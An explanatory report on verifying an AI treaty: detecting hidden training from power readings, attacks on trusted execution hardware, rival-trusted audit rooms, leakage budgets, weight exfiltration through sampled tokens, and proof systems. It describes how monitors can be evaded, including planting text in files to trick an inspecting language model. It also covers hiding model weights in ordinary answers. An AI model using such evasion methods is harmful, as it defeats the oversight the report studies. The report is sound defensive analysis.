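The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping segments. In each segment it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a path from segment to segment that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score of a path is:

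V = (sum of L − sum of J) / N

L is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the typical level in its segment, on a logarithmic scale. J is the number of frequency steps the path jumps between one segment and the next, and N is the number of segments. The detector keeps the highest score of any path. Training should score well because its frequency is strong and changes gradually. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, so any path that follows it loses points.

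The researchers ran the detector on simulated sites that mainly ran inference and set the alarm threshold at the score that only 1 percent of five-minute windows exceeded. A day has 288 such windows, so an inspector who responded to every alarm would respond to about three false ones a day at each honest site.

The detector therefore combines evidence across windows. For each window, it calculates p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1 / (2√p). A window in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by at least 5, while a typical inference window reduces it by about 30 percent. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. If training-free windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1 percent however long the verifier watches. The detector raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without hidden training.

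When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs from a single five-minute window, even with severe drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent without drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

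### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise, including irregular pauses, smoother changes in power, and mixing the run with other work. Only one hid a large share of windows from the detector, by varying the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm broke up. The best version hid 73 percent of the windows, but the detector still caught 87 percent of the runs within a day. Of the 26 simulated runs that escaped detection, 25 would probably have remained undetected however long the verifier watched.

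This disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. In tests on a language model with 30 million parameters, the most effective version required 93 percent more compute to reach the same accuracy, or 81 percent more after the training settings were tuned. Another version required 267 percent more, and the detector still caught, within six hours, every run that used it.

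Nearly doubling the cost of training would deter most companies. A state might accept it, especially if the treaty had stopped its rivals and it no longer had to hurry. The increase could also be different for a frontier model, which has thousands of times as many parameters as the one in the experiment.

A bigger reservation is that all the power readings were simulated. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu, who based their model on published measurements but couldn't test it against power records from a real AI site because those are proprietary. The simulated inference has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The false-alarm rate depends on what inference looks like, so it is the least certain of their results.

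### How much work a meter can miss

The same three researchers reached a much less encouraging result in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which examines how much computation an operator could hide from a verifier that knows only the total energy a chip has used. On an A100, the energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and also on the numbers themselves. An operator could therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, claim that it required high-energy ones, and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

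The largest amount that could go unnoticed, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

- energy: h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + b
- time: (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation can range from r₀ to r₁, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and g is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared format. Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which run twice as fast, so g = 2. The measurements give r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10 and c = 0.51 trillionths of a joule, with b = 0.26. The worst case is when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. Both limits are then 1.16, so meter readings can't rule out hidden work with 1.16 times as many operations as the whole chip could perform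 in the declared format.

There may be no real schedule that can reach that limit. In tests, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

A verifier with more information could lower the limit. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would bring it to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without the clock speed, the limit would stay at about 1. Assuming that the hidden work used as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads would lower the limit to 0.071, and ruling out a cold, idle chip would bring it to 0.059.

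Even at the lowest figure, an operator could hide enough computation to violate a strict treaty. If that figure applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 590 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 days, although they would take 54 years to reach 10^27.

The two studies are compatible because they use different information. The rhythm can suggest that a site is training something, but total energy is a poor guide to how much. If a treaty allows small training runs, their rhythms would also set off the detector, which couldn't show whether a run was over the limit.

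### Look-alikes and missing rhythms

A power reading also can't show which model a site is training. For that, the verifier would need other evidence, such as training records.

Work that isn't training can have a training-like rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five examples, including a repeating non-AI program, a power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three different classifiers labeled all five as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm from Kimpson's check on declared work is also limited, since it shows only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare. Either kind of alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

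The facility detector is meant for runs in which all the chips take each step together, so it may miss low-communication training, where the rhythms of separate groups of chips may not line up. A hundred equal power swings with random timing add up to a swing only about ten times as large as one of them, rather than the hundred times they would reach if synchronized. The detector may also miss slower runs, because it doesn't search for cycles longer than about 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports measured power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Searching for the longer cycles would require longer recordings.

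Operators also have innocent reasons to smooth their power draw, because large swings can destabilize the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a data center's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a range that includes the detector's entire search band. Kimpson and colleagues note that data-center and grid operators already treat smoothing training loads as an engineering problem. A missing rhythm is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training.

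Smoothing doesn't always erase the signal. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) points out that if the smoothing equipment responds in proportion to the load, it weakens the rhythm without changing its frequency. Large batteries could flatten the rhythm completely, but the verifier could put another meter between the batteries and the chips. If the batteries were inside the racks, the verifier would need many more meters.

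### A test on a real site

Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the hardware. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a smaller project by Rahman, with six consumer graphics cards and sensors for current, magnetic fields, heat and sound. The project could show how signals from several chips combine, but not how they change as they pass through the power equipment of a large data center.

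A decisive test would need a working site with thousands of chips and its normal power smoothing switched on. The verifier's team would install meters at the main feed and closer to the chips, then finalize its detector and alarm threshold before the test began. For several months, the site would serve real customers and run ordinary jobs with regular cycles. A separate team that knew exactly how the detector worked would secretly start training runs of different sizes and types, including low-communication ones, and disguise them however it liked.

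If the detector caught 59 out of 59 hidden runs, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar runs. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in a thousand would take about 3,000 days of honest operation without an alarm, or 100 days at 30 sites. The organizers should also record how much each disguise slowed training or reduced what the model learned. If meters could detect the rhythm near the racks but not at the main feed, a treaty could still use power meters, but it would need thousands of them and much closer access to the chips.

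## Can a state trust verification hardware built by its rival?

A power meter beside the racks is useful only if both governments accept it, and each has reason to object to one supplied by the other. Suppose the United States wants to monitor a Chinese data center. The United States will worry that a Chinese-built meter reports false readings, while China will worry that an American-built one records secrets and sends them home. Network taps, audit computers and chips that report on themselves all raise the same problem. Similar distrust already affects ordinary trade. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its chips.

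Cankaya assumes that a state facing the most capable kind of rival would distrust any chip it hadn't made at home, even after inspecting it. It would also distrust foreign software unless someone had mathematically proved it correct.

Cheating would still be difficult for either side. A host that disabled a monitoring device would give itself away, because the reports would stop. To avoid detection, it would have to make the device produce false records good enough to pass later audits. A verifier that planted a spying device would have to get the stolen data out of the building by hiding it in the device's reports, leaking it through a side channel such as radio, or recruiting an inspector or guard.

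### Alterations that inspection can miss

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a trojan may need to affect only a few of them. Researchers have made trojans by changing only the doping, the trace impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. Such a chip has no extra components and its layout matches the design, so Cankaya considers these trojans nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

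*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways an attacker could interfere with a chip between its design and the end of production. For example, a supplier could hide a trojan in a block of circuitry it licenses to the chip's designer, or someone could replace one of the dies inside a finished package. Cankaya and colleagues note that a software update cannot repair such changes. Ilhan and colleagues find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, so they recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. They suggest that neutral organizations could help carry out the checks.

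Commercial secrecy makes inspection even harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security features in NVIDIA's AI chips, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Inserting a trojan requires access to a chip's design or factory, but a server's owner has easier ways to attack the chip. Trusted execution environments are supposed to protect programs from the owner, and many proposals for self-reporting chips depend on the signed statements these environments produce. Since September 2025, academics have repeatedly defeated Intel's and AMD's versions. Several of the attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

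KU Leuven researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the interposer for their Battering RAM attack for less than €50. With limited access to a server's motherboard, they extracted protected data from Intel and AMD machines, and they say the attack can be done without leaving a trace. The WireTap attack also required physical access and cost less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, extracting the key that an Intel server uses for attestation took 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers showed that someone with the key could falsely prove that a computer was storing data for a blockchain network. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

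*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to current servers. The attack required physical access and control of the server's operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had estimated around $170,000 for a similar setup. The attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which allowed the attacker to sign any report.

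For a treaty verifier, the most worrying result is an attack on NVIDIA's AI chips, whose attestation depends partly on the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own, then ran AI work without any of the protection the attestation was supposed to guarantee. A state could use the same method to claim that its chips were running approved software.

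A newer attack, DDRop, can be set up in one brief visit. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used $159 worth of parts and needed control of the server's software. On Intel servers, they made their own program pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on up-to-date versions of this Intel system could only read data, not alter it.

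Other attacks require only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's first generation of these processors. An owner with that secret could lie about which firmware a machine was running. *Mior* (2026) reports an attack that lets the operator of an AMD server read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestations.

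Intel responded to the 2025 interposer attacks in its *TEE.fail* (2025), saying that its products' protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

That is a reasonable answer for most cloud customers, who don't expect Amazon or Microsoft to tamper with their servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, explains that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack it. In a treaty, the host is the party under suspicion, so these products can't provide reliable evidence unless someone else guards the servers.

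Guards would also have to be in place before the owner had a chance to tamper with the server. Inspectors might find an interposer left in a server, but a stolen attestation key keeps working after the owner removes the interposer. An owner who had an hour alone with the server before monitoring began could steal the key and forge reports until someone revoked it. Chuang and colleagues say that some users of these systems now want proof that a processor is in a secure location before they trust it.

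### Preventing tampering or revealing it

Some protections stop an attacker from tampering with a device, while others only show afterwards that it happened. Evidence of tampering may be enough for the verifier, because a state that wants to appear compliant must avoid leaving any. The host needs prevention, since finding a spying device doesn't bring back stolen model weights. Prevention is also necessary for chips that enforce limits, because an owner who disables the limits could finish a forbidden training run before the next inspection.

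Intrusion-detecting enclosures are meant to prevent tampering. One common design wraps a device in a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills through the mesh, the device detects the damage and erases its keys. Most such enclosures need a battery to detect attacks while the device is switched off or in transit. Enclosures for AI chips must also let out a lot of heat, about 700 watts for an H100, without giving an attacker a way in. The company TamperSec offers enclosures for AI hardware, which Cankaya and colleagues list among the proposed solutions.

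Physical fingerprints rely on tiny manufacturing differences that even the factory can't reproduce. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that measures these differences. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protective envelope that uses this idea. The device derives its key from the envelope's electrical properties, so a hole in the envelope changes those properties and the device can no longer recover the key. The protection works without a battery.

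Software can also fingerprint an existing chip by timing how quickly its different parts reach different areas of memory. This could reveal that someone had swapped the chip, but not that the chip already contained a trojan when inspectors took the first fingerprint.

Sensors inside a chip can detect interference such as sudden changes in voltage. AMD announced a line of processors with this kind of protection in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. A layer of silicon containing sensors covers the back of the processor, which won't start if someone has removed the layer or tampered with it. The fastest model performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's peak, so it would be better suited to a monitoring device than to training large models.

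AMD doesn't expect to have samples until the second half of 2027, with production to follow in the first half of 2028, so outsiders can't yet test its claims. Even if the protection works, it defends the chip only against whoever holds it, and a Chinese inspector would still have to trust AMD as the chip's maker.

Seals are the simplest option, but they only reveal tampering, and only when someone checks them. Cankaya doubts that any of these methods will soon, if ever, protect unguarded hardware from a highly capable state.

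### A chip that both sides design

Placing a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, as some have proposed, requires both states to trust that processor. Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to be most valuable in international agreements, which is also where that trust is hardest to establish.

The two states could try to build trust in the hardware by designing the chip together and publishing the design. A factory would make more chips than they needed while inspectors from both countries watched. Each side would then choose chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the design. The states would assign the remaining chips to machines at random, so that neither could steer an altered chip to a particular place.

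Random sampling works well when an alteration is visible. Suppose a state has altered 100 out of 100,000 guarantee processors, enough to free 100 H100s from supervision. As with audits of network records, checking 3,000 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If examiners recognized only half of the altered chips in the sample, they would need to take apart about 6,000. But if the alteration was in the doping and no microscope could reveal it, examiners would not find it even if they destroyed the whole batch.

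Experience with nuclear verification is discouraging. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust to check warheads. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The components around a chip need to be trustworthy too. A network tap receives data as light and needs a sophisticated signal processor to convert it into bits, and that processor could contain a trojan. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for such parts takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one government has to trust them. A joint chip therefore seems most plausible for a simple task such as computing hashes, since a processor that analyzes everything an AI chip does would be much harder to check.

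### Separate computers that check each other

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building complex processors that both rivals can trust. If each side uses its own computers, the only parts that both have to trust are simple optical ones. A splitter made of fused glass fibers, for example, contains no electronics that could alter the data, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Either side could also replace a splitter without warning and take the original to a laboratory.

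Suppose China wants to audit an answer that an American data center recorded months earlier. The isolated audit room contains a Chinese computer, an American computer and one from a third country.

China's request enters the room over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser and the receiving end has only a light detector, so it can't send anything back. The American operator uses splitters to watch the link in case a signal travels in the wrong direction.

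Splitters send identical copies of the operator's recorded traffic to the three computers, and each computer audits the traffic and reaches a verdict. The verdict has to be very short, such as "pass" or the hash of a suspicious record, so that it can carry little hidden information. Other splitters let the computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts match.

The Chinese computer could still hide data in the timing of its verdict or in subtle changes to the light. To prevent this, the verdict passes through an American relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then back into light. The relay then sends the verdict on at a time the Chinese computer doesn't control. The relay itself might change the verdict, so a splitter on its far side sends a copy back to the Chinese computer, which checks that the verdict hasn't changed.

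If the American computer reported a false result, it would disagree with the Chinese one. If the Chinese computer tried to send out model weights, its message wouldn't match the American computer's. Each government therefore needs to trust only its own computer and the optical parts. A computer could still be rigged to cause disagreements, each of which would leak one bit, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

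The computer that each side trusts has to be simple, but rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips. Cankaya proposes that the trusted computer send the recorded inputs to an untrusted AI chip without revealing the answer the operator claims to have produced, so that a rigged chip couldn't just copy it. The trusted computer would then compare the chip's answer with the claimed one.

This precaution is weaker if the same government controls the chip and the claim, because it could program the chip in advance to produce the false answer. China would have reason to worry about this if it had to use NVIDIA chips to audit an American data center. The emulator that Cankaya tested could help, since it runs on ordinary processors, which China could make itself.

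Cross-checking has other weaknesses. If the computers share a design flaw, one attack could defeat all of them. Cankaya cites an earlier prototype that was meant to run on different kinds of processor, but its builders tested it with 30 identical ones on a single chip. The American relay also controls the route out, so the Chinese computer has no agreed way to raise an alarm if it detects that the relay has changed a verdict. Countries that can't make their own chips would have to rely on another country's computer.

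The Chinese computer would also sit in an American building, where someone could attack it with an interposer. Cross-checking therefore still requires guards, but they have less to protect. They would have to guard the network taps and an audit room that might hold only three racks, while a data center with 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 NVL72 racks.

Separate computers look like the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, because they can work with existing AI chips and don't depend on finding every trojan. They are less useful for proposals that put a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, where there is no room for a guarded audit and a set of rival computers. Those proposals still need a chip that both sides can trust.

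### Sabotage as a test

A blind test could show whether a joint chip is realistic. A neutral laboratory would publish the design of a simple security chip, have a factory make several hundred, and secretly arrange for some to contain trojans. A few of the trojans would alter only the doping. Teams from both countries would take the chips apart and say which they thought were altered. If they found nearly all of the trojans with few false alarms, the states could calculate how many chips to sample. If they kept missing the doping trojans, random sampling couldn't make a joint chip trustworthy.

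Testing the cross-check would require a working model of it. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough to represent a much larger site. One team of attackers would try to smuggle a secret file out through the verifier's equipment, while another would try to get a false record past an audit. Both teams should have copies of the system to practice on, because a real state could rehearse in secret and use only the attacks that worked reliably. Each government would also want its own intelligence agencies to attack a copy in private, since neither would reveal its best methods in a public contest.

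Some rounds should give the attackers a few minutes alone with the other side's computer. If they succeeded only in those rounds, better guards and enclosures might be enough to secure the system. If they also succeeded without touching the hardware, the system would need a new design.

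## Can compliance be proved without exposing model and military secrets?

Even a monitoring device that both governments trust has to examine data that one of them wants to hide. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a rival could learn from its training code and data how to build the next one. Customers expect their prompts to stay private, and an army won't want a foreign government to know what it asks its models. The layout of a data center would help someone planning to sabotage it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

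The verifier needs to know much less than the operator wants to hide:

| What the operator wants to hide | What the verifier needs to know | What could leave the site |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the model is on an approved list | Yes or no |
| Training code and data | Whether the run stayed under the compute limit | Yes or no |
| Customers' prompts and answers | Whether anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose | Yes or no, with the hash of any suspicious record |
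| Military uses | Whether classified work followed the rules | Yes or no, though the answer itself may be secret |
| Layout of the site | Whether any chips or cables lie outside the monitored area | Inspectors have to see some of it |

A yes-or-no answer works best when a computer can settle the question, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose is partly a matter of judgment. If the answer is yes, the accused government will want to see the evidence, so the two sides need to agree in advance on when to disclose more.

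They also have to agree on the questions. A verifier that could ask anything might ask for the weights one bit at a time.

### Inside the auditing room

Cankaya's auditing room is designed to produce such short answers. The operator supplies the records behind the hashes the verifier picked. Computers from both sides and a third party then repeat the work and check it for violations, and the room releases a verdict only if the computers agree. If the records pass, the room can return just the hashes the verifier sent in.

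Screening for forbidden uses is the hardest step to automate. One option is Agentic Witnessing, a protocol cited by Cankaya in which a language model inspects private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits of information. However, an operator could plant text in the files that tricks the model into passing them.

Nuclear arms control offers simpler precedents. CIVET, a system for inspecting warheads, analyzes readings from a radiation detector and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware. Both support the idea that inspectors can check compliance without seeing the secret data, but each handles one narrow kind of measurement, while an AI auditing room would have to rerun large models and evaluate their outputs.

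Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in ordinary data centers and building a separate "mutually verified data center," possibly on neutral ground, to run privacy-preserving computations. A shared center would be easier to guard than a room in every data center, and secrets could leak from fewer places. But confidential data would have to travel to it, and both states would have to trust the same center. In Cankaya's design, the data stays in the building and each state can rely on its own computer.

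Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules about data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya's auditing room is meant to be ready much sooner, but it is still a design.

### How a verdict can leak

Short verdicts and controlled release times would block most hidden messages, but the verifier's computer could still be programmed to signal the verifier's government by causing a disagreement, which stops a verdict from coming out. Cankaya counts each deliberate disagreement as one leaked bit and proposes a leakage budget, an agreed number of disagreements beyond which the two sides investigate.

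One bit per fault may be too low an estimate. In a room that runs 3,200 checks a day, a rigged computer can choose which check to spoil. If its government can tell which one failed, that choice conveys log₂ 3,200 bits, or nearly 12. At one fault a day, leaking a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take almost two billion years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 22 days.

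The leakage budget therefore has to protect the smallest valuable secret in the room. Operators could keep encryption keys out of the room. They could also insist on a single combined daily result, which would hide which check had failed and reduce the leak to about one bit a day, but the verifier would learn less about genuine failures.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who has taken over a server can smuggle secrets out in the model's answers, which leave the data center anyway, without using the auditing room. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who hides the model's weights in the server's choice of words for an accomplice to collect. Their defense re-runs a random sample of answers on a trusted server with the same random seed. Rounding noise left more than one plausible token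 at only about 2 percent of positions.

If the checker would accept A tokens at some position, the attacker can hide at most log₂ A bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. The researchers calculated this limit for four models, using answers to 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the defense reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

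The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the amount that leaks each day. Suppose a 1,000-gigabyte model sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. An attacker who controlled all of that traffic could steal the weights in a day. If only 0.5 percent of it can carry hidden data, the theft takes 1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days. The estimate assumes the attacker has no side channels and can't predict which answers the owner will check.

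Rinberg and colleagues left open how suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method labeled dangerous. This rule flagged nearly all honest traffic and missed a simple attack by someone who didn't know the random seed. Their own test, which combines evidence across many answers, caught that attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

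An attacker who knew the seed did better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new test never caught a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers, which was enough to leak roughly 2,000 bits, or about eight encryption keys. At a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the same rate would leak a terabyte in about eight days, although a longer test might catch it.

Treaty audits would require the same records as this defense. A government that agreed to the audits could therefore better protect its own models from theft, if the audits didn't create new leaks.

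### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the auditing room unnecessary, because no foreign device would have to handle the secrets. They rely on checks that can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier can pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) = Cr. This is much faster than multiplying the tables, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail.

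Proof systems for AI extend this kind of random check to a model's whole calculation. The operator first commits to the weights and intermediate results, then answers the checks in masked form. The verifier can confirm that the equations hold without seeing the numbers.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya points out that even this speed could be useful for random sampling. A hundred chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that is about 56 chips' worth of work.

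*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that four changes to zkLLM's software barely reduced its proving time in one test, from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Newer systems have made much larger gains. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of the small model GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than an earlier system.

The fastest results for large models came in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

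| System | Model | Speed on one chip | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens a second | No |

FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, so one H100 could make about 9,400 proofs a day, nearly as many as 100 older chips running zkLLM. But by default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. Sable checks every token, but its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

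Both systems prove computations done by an integer version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that is hard to prove. The integer version doesn't always choose the same words, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original on 86.3 percent of tokens. A proof about the integer version therefore can't confirm a recorded answer from the original. States could require data centers to serve the integer version, but Sable's took 1.86 seconds for a job that standard software did in about 1.1.

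*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation instead, with some allowance for rounding. This avoids another leak, which occurs when the two versions disagree and the operator's failure to produce a proof reveals something about the hidden calculation. But Song's default settings can accept an answer even if nearly half of the computation behind it was wrong. Those settings may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but a treaty would need much stricter ones. Reducing the allowance to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

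Other shortcuts give up some secrecy. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) can commit to a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. However, each of this method's proofs discloses some of the model's weights and internal values.

Even a perfect proof covers only the work the operator declares. The verifier would still need network taps or other evidence that the chips did nothing else. For now, the auditing room looks more practical for checking existing models because it can repeat their exact arithmetic. Zero-knowledge proofs would become more attractive if operators agreed to run integer models or if researchers found an efficient way to prove the original rounding.

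### Military data centers

Military sites are harder to verify because almost any fact about them may be sensitive. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Treaty negotiators have three main options for computing that has to stay there.

Exempting military chips from verification protects military secrets best, but the verifier learns nothing about how the state uses them. How dangerous this is depends on the treaty's compute limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 exempt H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days but would need 40 years to reach 10^27. A small exemption might therefore be acceptable under a high limit. The other side would still want to count the exempt chips, because otherwise the military could keep adding more.

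Coarse sensors could measure a site's total power use or confirm that a group of chips was switched off. They wouldn't reveal code or data, but they also couldn't show which model was running or what it was for. Even power readings might reveal a military secret, since a sudden rise could show that an army was preparing for an operation. The sensors could instead report only when power use exceeded an agreed level, but this would give the verifier less evidence of hidden training.

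**Managed access** would let inspectors in under restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. At a military data center, the host might cover unrelated equipment and let inspectors choose random racks to audit. The verifier would learn more than it could from sensors, but it couldn't be sure what was under the covers. The host would have to reveal some information about the site and risk leaking classified data during an audit.

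Experts disagree about whether armed forces would accept such checks. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to work even if a treaty covers secret military and intelligence work in data centers, but they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort. Barnett is more doubtful than they are about military data centers, at least until leaders fear a catastrophe.

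How much verification reveals probably depends as much on the type of rule as on the method of inspection. An army could let inspectors count its chips without revealing what it uses them for. But if a treaty banned particular military uses, even an honest yes-or-no answer about compliance could reveal part of a war plan.

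## How could a state cheat, and how likely is it to be caught?

Any limit on what inspectors may see gives a government a way to hide forbidden work. It could do this work in a data center it has declared, or on chips its rivals don't know about.

### Six ways to cheat

In the table below, misdescribing work means filing a false record of it. Disguising work means changing how it runs so that it appears compliant when measured.

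| Strategy | Main check against it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips off the books | Production accounts, satellites, informants | Small sites, and chips hidden before the first count |
| Misdescribe declared work | Replaying random samples of committed records | Rare violations, and changes small enough to pass as rounding noise |
| Disguise the work | Comparing power and traffic with declared work | Small jobs, and disguises that no detector has met |
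| Corrupt the monitors | Guards, and separate computers for each side | Flaws that the computers share |
| Split work into pieces below the threshold | Chip registers, memory limits, financial records | Networks of small sites with unregistered chips |
| Prepare in secret, then leave the treaty | Early warning and the threat of a response | Anything the state does after leaving |

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. A working site might escape detection completely, but rivals would have a better chance of noticing its construction or maintenance, provided their satellites were watching the shipyards and cable-laying ships involved. Scher and Thiergart point out that some military reactors already produce enough power for such a site, so electricity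 records might not reveal it.

A state could try to evade an agreement by splitting a training run across a secret network of small sites. MIRI's draft agreement originally left room for this because it covered clusters according to their computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft's memory limit came later, in response to simulations of such networks. The limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, and technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of them.

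The memory limit also makes a violation easier to prove. An unregistered cluster above the limit is a violation whatever its use, so inspectors don't have to show that a small site was part of something larger, which its owner could deny. For networks that stay below the limit, Rahman suggests adapting methods from money-laundering investigations, in which banks look for customers who split a large payment to avoid reporting rules. Short-notice inspections could also help, because evidence at one site might expose the others. Rahman concedes that none of these tools alone would stop a determined state.

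At declared sites, the question is how much unexplained work a verifier can tolerate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three standards, any one of which would convince its author that checks on inference could substantially slow secret training:

- proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- replay that leaves less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing data free to carry hidden messages

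The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of chips takes 43 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues tested a defense against weight theft, but it left up to 0.5 percent of the data free to carry stolen weights, which is 50 times too much. Exact replay might do better.

Monitoring cannot stop a state from leaving an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty after inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations.

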